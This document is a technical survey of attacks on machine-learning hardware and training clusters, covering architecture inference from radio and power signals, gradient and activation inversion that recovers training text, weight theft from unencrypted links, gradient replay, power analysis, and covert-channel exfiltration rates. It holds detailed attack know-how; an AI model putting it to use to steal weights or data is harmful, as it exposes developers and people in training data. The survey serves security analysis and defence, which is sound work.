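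The researchers trained one classifier to identify the operations and others to estimate their sizes. They then adjusted the sizes so that each layer's output matched the next layer's input. They reconstructed networks as deep as ResNet101, an image-recognition network with about 100 layers. The signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data but not on the data's values, so the method could not recover weights. Other researchers have since extracted information about weight values with a different kind of analysis.

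A sensor has to be very close to the cable because the magnetic field weakens quickly with distance. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit by using an antenna to pick up radio emissions. Parts of a GPU emit a radio signal continuously, and its strength changes when the GPU reads or writes its memory, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Each layer uses memory in its own way, so the changes in strength follow the sequence of layers.

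In tests on five consumer GPUs, the attack identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and their sizes with 94.0% accuracy. It worked through walls and at distances of up to six metres, though these are overall figures and accuracy at the greatest distance may have been lower. The attack can recover a model the attacker has never seen, because it reconstructs the model layer by layer. The method needs many examples of how known layers affect the signal, and it works best when the attacker knows which type of GPU the victim has.

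Some attackers may be able to use a GPU's built-in sensors instead of installing their own. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 seven times per second, using a standard tool that requires no special permission. Their scenario is a cloud where two customers rent separate partitions of the same GPU. The sensors measure the whole card, so each customer's readings also reflect what the other is doing.

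The attack identified a language model's family from two-minute recordings with 89% accuracy on average. Four of the eight models belonged to the same family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. The attack then identified either the number of layers or the number of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) with 100% accuracy, but it had only four candidates to choose from in one family and two in the other. Its accuracy in identifying the family hardly changed when another program was running on the GPU.

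Like the timing attacks, this attack identifies a known model from a short list, which is much easier than working out the structure of an unreleased one. Power and temperature both rose with model size, which might help narrow down the possibilities, but less so for a model large enough to keep the GPU at its power limit.

Even partial knowledge of a model's structure can help with other attacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to build substitutes for two image-recognition models and then altered images until they fooled the substitutes. The same images fooled the original models 93% of the time on average.

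NVIDIA told the researchers that customers with security-sensitive workloads, including those using confidential computing or partitioned GPUs, should have telemetry disabled. That advice conflicts with using telemetry to verify limits on training. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier never sees weights, training data or the model's settings. But their readings include power and temperature, the two that Chaudhuri and colleagues used to infer layers and attention heads. An inspector who needs only a yes-or-no answer could avoid some of the risk by leaving the raw readings at the site.

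### Applying these attacks to a cluster

Six metres is far enough to observe a server from the next room, but a training cluster has many GPUs within that distance, and Xiao and colleagues reconstructed models from the emissions of one GPU at a time. The racks would also block some of the radiation, even without deliberate shielding.

Synchronisation would probably help an attacker with an antenna less than one with a power meter. When all the GPUs reduce their power together, the reductions add up. Radio signals from separate cards are not in phase, so they can partly cancel even when the cards are doing the same work. GPUs in different pipeline stages also process different layers at the same moment, which would mix the patterns the attacker is trying to separate.

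An attacker who gets a sensor onto one GPU's power cable avoids the interference but sees only that GPU's part of the model. With eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, the GPU computes one-eighth of each layer for only a quarter of the layers. To scale the measurements up to the whole model, the attacker would first have to find out how the developer had divided it. The attacker would also have to account for backward passes and for pauses while the GPU waits for others, neither of which occurred in the inference experiments.

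As with timing attacks, averaging over many steps would reduce noise, but none of the three teams tested their method on a training run.

Running the finished model takes fewer GPUs than training it, which makes it an easier target. Installing it on a single server in an ordinary office or at a customer's site exposes its structure under conditions much closer to those of the published experiments.

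## Recovering training data from gradients and activations

Timing, traffic metadata and power draw reveal little about individual training documents. An attacker who can read the tensors learns much more, because every gradient and activation depends on the text that produced it. The attacker might tap an unencrypted link or run malicious code on a worker, a machine that processes a share of the data. Gradient inversion computes training examples from their gradients. Researchers have used it to recover whole batches of short sentences almost word for word, but those batches were thousands of times smaller than those used in frontier training.

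### How a gradient contains its input

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called a bias, to each output:

output i = (weight i1 × input 1) + (weight i2 × input 2) + … + bias i

The output error measures how much the loss changes when output i changes. A small increase in weight ij changes output i by that increase times input j, so the weight's gradient is the output error times input j. An increase in the bias changes output i by the same amount, so the bias's gradient is the output error. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives input j.

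Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the error for one output is 0.2. The weight gradients are then 0.6 and 1.0, and the bias gradient is 0.2. An attacker can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover 3 and 5 without knowing the weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) credits this observation to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues. Many language models have no biases, but the weight gradients alone still give the ratios between the input values.

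Training on a batch sums the gradients of its examples, which mixes the examples. If the inputs (3, 5) and (1, 9) have errors of 0.2 and 0.1, the summed weight gradients are 0.7 and 1.9, and the summed bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient would recover a single input exactly, but here it gives about (2.3, 6.3), a weighted average of the two. In a language model, each token counts as a separate example, so even one sentence produces a mixture.

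Each output of a layer has its own errors, so its gradient mixes the inputs in different proportions. A layer with thousands of outputs provides thousands of different mixtures, which an attacker can use to separate the inputs.

### Gradient matching

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced an attack that recovers complete training examples from an intercepted gradient. The attacker, who knows the model's weights, starts with a random input and label, computes their gradient, and measures its squared difference from the intercepted one. The attacker then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the input and label to reduce this difference. When the two gradients match, the adjusted input is usually very close to the real one.

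The attack recovered nearly exact images from a modified image-recognition network and most of the wording of three sentences from BERT, an early language model. Because words can't be adjusted in small steps, Zhu and colleagues adjusted embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and then looked up the word nearest to each result. The attack worked only for batches of up to eight examples and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

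*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two later attacks that adapted gradient matching to text. TAG changed how the attacker measures the difference between gradients, and LAMP added a random search guided by a second language model. Neither worked well on larger batches. On batches of eight sentences in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, LAMP scored less than 9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens.

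### A proof for one kind of network

When gradient matching fails, either the gradient lacks the necessary information or the search got stuck. Wang, Lee and Lei prove that a single gradient contains enough information in at least some networks. Their main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and inputs of d numbers, under these assumptions:

- The hidden layer's weights are random, and all the output weights equal 1/m.
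- Every input has length 1, and none is a weighted sum of the others.
- The batch contains at most about d^(1/4) examples.
- The number of neurons is at least roughly proportional to d.
- The activation function, which each neuron applies to its result, is neither linear nor quadratic.

Under these conditions, an efficient algorithm recovers every input with an average error of at most about √(d/m) times a factor that depends on the data and the activation function. Quadrupling the number of neurons, m, halves this bound. The last assumption is essential because a linear activation function would mix the inputs in the same proportions in every output, so the attacker could recover only one weighted sum of them.

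For inputs of 8,192 numbers, the batch-size limit of d^(1/4) is only about 9.5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to a partly trained language model processing millions of tokens. It does show that a model can leak its training data before it has memorised anything, and that a failed attack is weak evidence that the data are safe.

### Exact recovery from language models

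*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) replaced trial and error with a pass-or-fail test for each candidate token. Each row of a layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors, one per token. If a batch contains two tokens, every row lies in the plane defined by their two vectors. With T tokens, the rows lie in a subspace of at most T dimensions. As long as T is smaller than the hidden size, the vector of a token that wasn't in the batch almost certainly falls outside that subspace, and so fails the test.

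The DAGER attack tests every token in the vocabulary against a gradient from the first layer and keeps those that fit. It then builds sentences one token at a time, checking each extension against a gradient from the second layer. The attacker needs to know the embeddings and the first layer's weights, but not the rest of the model. Once the number of tokens reaches the hidden size, the test no longer excludes any candidates.

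This limit explains why DAGER recovers more from larger models. GPT-2 has a hidden size of 768 and LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096, so a LLaMA-2 batch can contain several times as many tokens before the test fails.

Two attacks from 2026 work on gradients from larger batches. One of them, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026), generates many candidate sentences, computes each one's gradient, and selects the few whose gradients best add up to the intercepted one. It was most useful on batches of long film reviews. DAGER still worked well on a single long review, so the main difficulty was separating the documents, not handling their length.

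In federated learning, organisations train a model together by sharing gradients while keeping their data private. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers training sentences from those gradients. The attack subtracts the gradient of each sentence it recovers, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. It is mainly for models that run the two main parts of each layer in parallel.

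| Source | Model | Batch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32 short sentences | ROUGE-1 of 98–100 |
| Petrov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 128 short sentences | ROUGE-1 of 0–30 |
| Petrov and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 short sentences | ROUGE-1 of 98–99.7 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 16 reviews of up to 512 tokens | ROUGE-L of 76.4, against 31.6 for DAGER |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Parallel-layer models | Up to four times as many tokens as the hidden size | Up to 80.2% of sentences exactly |

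ROUGE-L also accounts for token order. In the last row, the highest recovery rate may not come from the largest batch. All these attackers knew the model's current weights, or at least those of the layers they needed.

### Activations between pipeline stages

Activations are easier to turn back into text than gradients because they are not summed across tokens. In the example 70-billion-parameter model, a pipeline message contains 8,192 vectors, one per token. Each vector is 16 KB, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. A larger batch gives no protection because it adds more vectors without mixing them. Activations also contain far more information per token than the expert selections from which Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed text.

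According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recent theoretical work shows that the activations of decoder-only models, which include most current language models, determine the input text under mild conditions. The practical question is how efficiently an attacker can find that text. The paper's method requires the model's weights, tokenizer and embeddings, but no knowledge of the text beyond the size of the activation tensor. Because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the attacker can work from left to right and check each guess before continuing.

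*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) considers an attacker who runs one pipeline stage of a jointly trained model. Gradient inversion is difficult because the attacker has only part of the model and its gradients, so the attacker instead trains a second model to convert activations into text.

If the victim is fine-tuning a public model, the attacker could practise on the public version, as with expert selections. Fine-tuning changes activations little. For the same text, activations before and after fine-tuning were close to 100% similar in early layers and more than 50% similar in later ones. A tap near the start of the pipeline is therefore probably the most useful for such an attacker.

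Recovery from activations can be almost complete, as in Yang and Liu's DNA experiment. To attack the pre-training of a secret model, the attacker would need either the weights or enough intercepted activations for which they already know the text.

### What each position on a ring reveals

Zhu and colleagues warned that any participant in a ring all-reduce could steal its neighbours' training data. How much it can steal depends on which transfers it can read. With p workers, the first transfer on each link carries 1/p of a single worker's gradient. Each later transfer in the first half of the operation carries a sum that includes values from one more worker.

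Part of a gradient may be enough to recover the inputs. In a ring of eight GPUs, one-eighth of a matrix with 4,096 rows is 512 rows, each a different mixture of the inputs. In principle, DAGER's test could then work on a batch of up to about 512 tokens, compared with about 4,096 for the whole matrix. Tensor parallelism would lower the limit further, because each GPU starts with only a slice of the matrix.

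An observer who can read the links on both sides of a worker can recover much more. In the three-GPU ring described earlier, GPU 0 sends its own chunk a unmixed at the start. It receives GPU 2's version of chunk c, adds its own, and sends the sum to GPU 1. Subtracting what GPU 0 received from what it sent gives its own chunk c. GPU 0 also completes the sum of chunk b and passes it on, so the same subtraction gives its own chunk b. The observer then has GPU 0's whole gradient, apart from rounding errors, even though most of it never crossed a link by itself. Two compromised neighbours could obtain the same gradient by comparing what one sent to GPU 0 with what the other received from it.

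A single compromised worker always receives the finished sum of gradients, and can subtract its own contribution to get the total for all the others. The attacker that Shrikanth and colleagues describe does this without reading transfers between other participants. It calculates the average gradient from the change in weights over a training step. A compromised worker does not need to invert its own gradient if it already handles the text, and in a cluster with a single owner it may be able to read the training files directly.

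A tap between sites would probably capture gradients that each site had already summed internally. Some forms of distributed training also exchange updates only after several local steps, which mixes the data further. This mixing doesn't necessarily prevent recovery. In one test by Petrov and colleagues, a participant trained GPT-2 for ten passes over 16 sentences, in batches of four, before sharing the result, and DAGER still achieved a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4.

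### Do large batches make the attack irrelevant?

When applied to the finished gradient sum, current gradient inversion methods mostly threaten only small fine-tuning jobs, because a frontier training step averages over millions of tokens. A Llama 3 training step has 16 million tokens, almost 1,000 times the largest model's hidden size of 16,384, whereas Shrikanth and colleagues reported exact recovery only up to four times the hidden size.

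The argument is weaker for one worker's gradient. If 128 copies of the model shared the 16 million tokens, each copy would process 125,000, about 7.6 times the hidden size. That is only about twice the highest ratio in those experiments. Some training setups save memory by exchanging gradients after every micro-batch. A micro-batch of one 8,192-token sequence would have half as many tokens as the hidden size, which is within DAGER's range. Nobody seems to have tested any of these attacks on a model of this size, and an attacker would first have to combine slices from many GPUs.

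A large batch doesn't necessarily remove the information needed to recover its tokens from the gradient. At 17 bits per token, 16 million tokens take up about 34 MB, while the gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. This comparison leaves open the possibility of better attacks than the current ones, but it doesn't prove that recovery is possible, because many of the gradient's numbers are redundant.

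During pre-training, the secrecy of the weights is probably a bigger obstacle to recovering training data than batch size. But sharded data parallelism sends the weights over the same links as the gradients, so one tap might collect both. An attacker with an older copy of the weights might also be able to update it using the intercepted gradients. An attacker who has the weights may no longer care about the training text, unless the text is more sensitive than the weights, as medical records might be.

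Averaging also gives little protection to rare tokens. In many models, the input embeddings are separate from the matrix used to predict tokens, so each input embedding receives a gradient only from occurrences of its own token. If a token occurs once in a batch of 16 million, its embedding's gradient comes entirely from that occurrence. Averaging makes this gradient smaller but doesn't mix it with any others. The attacker learns that the token was in the batch and gets a vector that depends on the surrounding text.

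Reconstructing that text is harder because most nearby tokens are common and their gradients are mixed. Shrikanth and colleagues require consistent evidence from at least three different tokens before they accept a sentence, so a passage with several rare names or codes is probably more exposed than ordinary prose. Rare tokens are harder to detect in models that use one matrix for both reading and prediction, because prediction adds a gradient to every token's row.

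Repetition increases the risk too. A passage that occurs 100 times in a batch contributes about 100 times as much to the gradient as one that occurs once, although developers usually try to remove duplicates before training. When fine-tuning, developers often train on a small dataset several times, which gives the attacker several chances to recover each document.

Confirming a guess should also be easier than recovering unknown text. An attacker who suspects that a particular document is in the training data can compute its gradient and look for it in the summed gradient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers used gradients to determine whether a given record was in a batch. It is unclear how well this works with millions of tokens.

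### Noise and compression

Zhu and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to gradients would stop their attack. The attack still worked when the noise had a variance of 0.001. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but reduced the image-recognition model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Rounding gradients to 8-bit integers also stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 53.7%. Storing them at 16 bits per value gave no protection.

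*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of noise needed also depends on the attack. DAGER requires a candidate vector to lie almost exactly in the right subspace, and a little noise moves the subspace enough to exclude the correct tokens. The TIGER attack instead gradually adjusts an embedding to bring it as close to the subspace as possible, using evidence from 15 layers. The table gives the paper's ROUGE-1 scores for both attacks on Gemma-3-4B with sequences of 16 tokens.

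| Standard deviation of the noise | TIGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 8 sequences | DAGER, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 | 0 |

Noise was much more effective when the batch was larger. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise barely affected a fine-tuned model's accuracy until the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level they used against the attacks. A developer might therefore be able to add enough noise to stop TIGER without losing much accuracy, at least in that fine-tuning task. The experiment did not include the other steps that formal privacy methods require, such as limiting how much each example can contribute.

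The evidence conflicts on whether DAGER can recover training data from 16-bit gradients. In Kalikman and colleagues' test, DAGER's score fell to zero when gradients were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER at 16 bits on two Llama models. The teams used different models and thresholds, and perhaps different 16-bit formats, which would matter because bfloat16 is less precise than float16. TIGER's result suggests that 16-bit storage is not a reliable defence.

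Compression looked like a more promising defence in 2019. When Zhu and colleagues set more than about 20% of the gradient's values to zero, starting with the smallest, their attack no longer produced recognisable images. Other researchers had already compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy, so this defence might do little harm to training and would also reduce network traffic.

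Compression is less clearly effective against the newer attacks on text. Setting individual values to zero shifts the gradient's rows out of their original subspace, which would probably defeat DAGER. TIGER tolerates small shifts, but Kalikman and colleagues did not test it on compressed gradients. Li and Li warn that severe compression could make their method discard the correct tokens at an early stage.

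## Recovering model weights

Most attacks on gradients and activations need at least some of the model's weights, and for many attackers the weights are the main target. An attacker could read them from a link, work them out from power draw or electromagnetic emissions, or have malicious code inside the cluster send them out through a covert channel. Reading them from a link is by far the fastest method if the link is unencrypted. Power and electromagnetic measurements have so far recovered only thousands of weights from small models, and a covert channel can only send weights that the malicious code can already read. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of any of these methods on a production training cluster, so the estimates for large models rest on calculations and on experiments with single GPUs.

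### Rebuilding a model from PCIe traffic

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) copied whole models by recording the traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. They considered a company that sells its model inside a device and protects the software, but has to leave the hardware in the customer's hands. The customer connects a protocol analyser, which records everything on a PCIe link, and lets the model process a single image.

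The weights cross the link as plain numbers, so the attacker doesn't have to infer their values but does have to find them among the other traffic. On one GPU, recognising a single handwritten digit produced about 1.08 million data packets, of which only about 20,000 were useful, and many arrived out of order. NVIDIA also doesn't publish the format of its GPU commands, so the researchers first ran known models and noted which GPU program belonged to which type of layer. To copy an unknown model, they put the packets back in order, picked out the commands that start programs or move data, and traced each layer's memory addresses back to the transfer that had loaded its weights.

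The researchers tested three image-recognition models, with 274,000 to 15 million weights, on three consumer GPUs. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes, and every copy scored exactly the same as its original on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked only layers that do nothing outside training. The researchers identified encrypting the PCIe link as a defence, but consumer GPUs of the time didn't support it.

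In a training cluster, weights cross PCIe when a run starts and whenever it restarts from a checkpoint. Restarts are common. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang et al., 2025) cites 419 failures during Meta's training of Llama 3, and a failure normally forces the whole job to restart. Sharded weights also cross PCIe at every step on their way to the network card. A tap on one GPU's connection captures only what that GPU loads, sends or receives, which in a large run may be a small part of the model.

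### What one tap on a ring collects

When N GPUs collect sharded weights with a ring all-gather, each GPU already has one piece and receives the other N − 1 from its neighbour. The link into each GPU therefore carries (N − 1)/N of the weights gathered in that group. For a 140 GB model, this is 122.5 GB in a ring of eight and 137.8 GB in a ring of 64.

The missing piece is the one that the receiving GPU stores. It differs from link to link, so a second tap on any other link in the ring would capture it. If the ring spans several servers, each network cable between them carries the same fraction of the weights as an NVLink connection inside a server, so an attacker on the network would not need to tap NVLink.

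Under any all-gather method, a GPU that starts with one of N pieces of the weights must receive the other N − 1, so an attacker who taps everything entering that GPU sees (N − 1)/N of the weights. In a ring, those pieces all arrive on one link, so tapping that link is enough.

One tap collects much less when the developer also uses other forms of parallelism. With eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, the 70-billion-parameter model is split among 32 groups that each gather a different 4.4 GB of weights, and a tap in one group reveals nothing about the weights in the others. The software may also spread one ring's traffic over several network cards, each connected to a separate network called a rail. In a ring of eight GPUs with traffic spread equally over eight rails, one cable would carry 4.4 GB × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.48 GB, which is 0.3% of the model. If the link is encrypted,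 the tap yields only the sizes and times of the transfers.

An attacker on an unencrypted link can record the weights in parts. The analyser in the Hermes experiments could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a 500 MB image-recognition model produced slightly more than that because of commands and other overhead. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggested recording different layers on different occasions. Training makes this easier because the weights cross the links again at every step and change little between steps, especially late in a run, when developers usually lower the learning rate. Ignoring overhead, 31 recordings of 4 GB would cover the 122.5 GB, although a 100 GB/s link would need a much faster instrument.

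Repetition would also help an attacker find the weights in the traffic. Activations and gradients change with the text, so a transfer that looks almost the same at every step probably contains weights. The attacker would still have to work out which numbers belong to which matrix.

### Replaying the gradients

Plain data parallelism sends only gradients during training, but these may be enough to reconstruct the weights. The optimizer calculates new weights from the old weights, the summed gradient, and any running averages it keeps of earlier gradients. An attacker who has the initial weights, the optimizer's settings and every summed gradient can repeat each update and arrive at the final weights.

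Bhardwaj and colleagues use this method to make backups. In their system, network switches copy the finished gradients to a few servers without GPUs, which keep a replica of the model and apply the same updates as the training GPUs. On a testbed with 12 training machines and four backup machines, the replica stayed up to date without noticeably slowing training. An attacker would find this harder, because the system relies on the cluster's cooperation. The replica starts from known weights, and the training machines mark each piece of the finished gradient so that the switches copy it exactly once.

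Like a tap on an all-gather, the backup system misses one chunk if it copies from only one link. In a ring of four, one link carries three of the four finished gradient chunks, so the system copies the fourth from a second link. An attacker with a single tap could use a partial sum in place of the missing chunk. In the three-GPU ring described earlier, the link from GPU 0 to GPU 1 never carries the finished chunk c, but it does carry the sum of c over GPUs 2 and 0, before GPU 1 adds its own contribution. In a ring of eight, the partial sum would include seven of the eight contributions, so it would probably be a good estimate of the full sum.

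Missing a step makes an exact replay impossible. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat a replica that has lost a gradient as invalid because training has to resume from exactly the right state, but an attacker might accept a less accurate copy. Errors in the attacker's copy don't affect later gradients, because those come from the real run. With the simplest optimizer, which multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, a missed step leaves the copy wrong by that one update.

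Most language models are trained with more complicated optimizers such as Adam, whose running averages would also be slightly wrong after a gap, though the effect fades over later steps. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, one missed step would put a weight of 0.01 off by roughly 1%. A few gaps might therefore do little harm, but thousands would probably make the recovered weights inaccurate. Nobody seems to have tested how many gaps an attacker could tolerate.

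Not knowing the initial weights may be a bigger obstacle than the gaps. PyTorch's standard tool for data parallelism copies these weights from one GPU to the others when a run begins, so an attacker who is present then could record them, but one who arrives later has to wait for a restart. Many developers also shrink unusually large gradients by a factor that depends on the size of the whole gradient. An attacker who sees only one slice of the gradient cannot calculate that factor.

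Replay is much easier when the victim fine-tunes a public model, because the attacker can download the starting weights and the run is short. For pre-training, replay matters mainly on links that carry gradients but no weights, such as a cable between two sites that each hold a complete copy of the model.

### How correlation power analysis works

An attacker who can't read the data on any link might still work out the weights by measuring a chip while it computes. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a secret value, predicts the power draw or emission that each guess implies, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements. Researchers developed the method to extract keys from cryptographic devices. In a neural network, they apply it to the multiply-accumulate, the small operation that makes up a matrix multiplication:

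new sum = old sum + weight × input

The chip keeps the sum in a register, a small store of bits. Overwriting a register takes energy roughly in proportion to the number of bits that change. If the attacker knows the input and the old sum, they can calculate how many bits would change for each possible weight.

Suppose the old sum is 0 and the secret weight is 3. For inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the new sums are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary. Because the old sum is 0, the number of register bits that change equals the number of 1s in the new sum. The table compares slightly noisy measurements with the predictions for three guesses of the weight.

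| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power (arbitrary units) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 | – |
| Bit changes if the weight is 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Bit changes if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.996 |
| Bit changes if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.08 |

The correct guess stands out, but a guess of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Such ties are most likely for the first weight in a sum, when the old sum is zero. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, describe a similar ambiguity in the floating-point numbers that neural networks use.

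Once the attacker has one weight, they can calculate the new sum and attack the next weight. After finishing a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the following layer. The many other circuits active at the same time add noise, so a real attack needs many recordings, called traces, that together cover a wide range of known inputs.

### Results on real GPUs

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were apparently the first to recover weights from a GPU by physical measurement (*BarraCUDA*, 2023). They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA modules for cameras, robots and drones. They removed the heatsink and held a magnetic probe near the capacitors that supply the chip with power. They assumed the attacker knew the model's structure and had a second, identical module to learn from when each weight affects the signal.

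On the Jetson Nano, the researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. This required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. On the Orin Nano, where the weights were 8-bit integers, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer with at most 3 million traces.

Searching for the right value took about six minutes per 16-bit weight, not counting the time to collect and align the traces. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 800,000 years to recover 70 billion weights. The searches can run in parallel, but 100,000 GPUs would still take about eight years.

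*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needed far fewer traces. It targeted Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. A Tensor Core does many multiplications at once, which hides each one among the others. But here the GPU multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs simultaneously, so the researchers added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 instead of treating 15 of them as noise.

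One attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The paper describing it gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. For one weight, combining signals from three moments in each trace reduced the number to just over 10,000.

The attack relied on chosen inputs. Each result that the GPU wrote to a register depended on four 8-bit weights, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight, which left 256 possible values to test. Guessing all four weights together would mean testing about 4.3 billion combinations, and the researchers expect it would also take more traces.

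They also tried to recover weights with an antenna 100 cm away, behind a sheet of glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They collected 2 million traces by repeating each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. Here each result depended on eight weights, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven. They then ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth in each of three matrices. The correct value came first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

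This shows that information about individual weights can reach an antenna a metre away, but the attack is not practical, as the researchers say. An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights might have to test about 18 trillion combinations for each weight while keeping the rest of the sum constant. That is especially difficult in a language model, because each token selects one of a fixed set of input vectors and the attacker can't freely choose the numbers in them.

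*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to recover a language model's generated tokens and its users' prompts, but not its weights.

### Why a large model in training is harder

BarraCUDA predicted that attacking more layers would not take more traces. Qaiss and colleagues found the opposite in a simulation with noise-free measurements. In an 11-layer network, approximate recovery of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number doubled with every layer, the last layer of an 80-layer model would take about 10²⁶ traces. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from a few layers of a small image-recognition network, but even much slower growth would be a serious obstacle.

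One reason is that the data become less varied in later layers, because a network gradually discards the details in which its inputs differ. Correlation works only if different inputs make the hardware draw different amounts of power. Random inputs make the problem worse. Qaiss and colleagues recovered more of a trained network when they fed it images of the kind it was meant to recognise. The BarraCUDA experiments used random inputs and random weights, as the earlier attacks on cryptographic keys had done.

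Rounding also hides differences between weights. In 16-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 9, adding 0.003 leaves it at 9, so no measurement of the register can show whether the product was 0.003 or 0.002. The sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products, which makes the later weights in a long sum harder to determine.

Even in these ideal conditions, the researchers did not recover every weight of an eight-layer network exactly from 150,000 traces, whereas recovering a key for AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than ten. They could not recover a complete working copy of a 21-layer network from 200,000 traces, and the computation for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

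With a realistic noise level, based on the BarraCUDA measurements, recovering just the first layer of a network took more than 10 million traces. Kraken's method makes better use of the same kind of signal and would presumably lower that number, but its physical tests also stopped at the first layer.

All these experiments measured finished models, whose weights stay the same while the attacker collects traces, but training changes the weights at every step. Within a single step, each weight still multiplies many inputs, about 125,000 if 128 copies of a model share a batch of 16 million tokens. That is close to the number of traces in the Kraken experiment, but the attacker would have to know the inputs, which depend on the training text and on every earlier layer.

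Data-center GPUs are also harder to measure. The BarraCUDA researchers think their attack could extend to them at greater expense, with a separate probe for each active processor block if the model is very large. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight such blocks, while the server version of NVIDIA's H100 has 132. A training run uses thousands of these GPUs, each holding a different slice of the model or processing a different share of the text.

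### Adapters are a smaller target

Attackers often don't need to recover a whole model, because its developer started from a public one. A common fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter alongside some of the weight matrices. Kraken argues that an attacker only has to recover the adapter and can download the rest.

An adapter consists of two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as the original weight matrix. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which has about 67 million weights, an adapter with an inner width of 16 has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, or 1/256 as many. If a developer adapts two such matrices in each of 80 layers, the adapters have about 42 million weights. At 2 bytes each, these weights occupy 84 MB, compared with 140 GB for the full model.

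This would still take a long time by physical measurement. At six minutes per weight, it would take about 480 years with one GPU and about half a year with 1,000. But the public weights would give the attacker a good approximation of the inputs to every layer, which should make the deeper layers easier to reach.

Developers often merge the adapter into the original weights before deploying the model. This slightly changes every weight in the adapted matrices, so the attacker can no longer measure the adapter separately. The same 262,144 numbers per matrix still determine these changes, so in principle the attacker would not have to measure all 67 million weights.

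The small size helps direct interception even more, because 84 MB crosses a 100 GB/s link in less than a millisecond. For replay, the attacker would need to record only 84 MB of gradients per step, if they are also stored at 2 bytes each.

### Sending weights through a covert channel

A covert channel is useful to an attacker whose code can already read the weights but can't send them out in the normal way. Copying 70 GB of weights over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than a minute.

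The table shows how long the channels described earlier would take to send the 84 MB adapter or a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per weight. The single-transfer rate comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the parallel-transfer rate comes from the March 2025 NVLink tests published as *NVBleed* (2025). The 5 kbit/s channel is hypothetical.

| Channel | Rate | 84 MB adapter | 70 GB model |
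|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory controller | 20 bit/s | 1.1 years | 890 years |
| Hypothetical slow channel | 5 kbit/s | 1.6 days | 3.5 years |
| NVLink, single transfers | 45.5 kbit/s | 4.1 hours | 142 days |
| NVLink, parallel transfers | 70.6 kbit/s | 2.6 hours | 92 days |
| L2 cache, reached over NVLink | 3.95 MB/s | 21 seconds | 4.9 hours |

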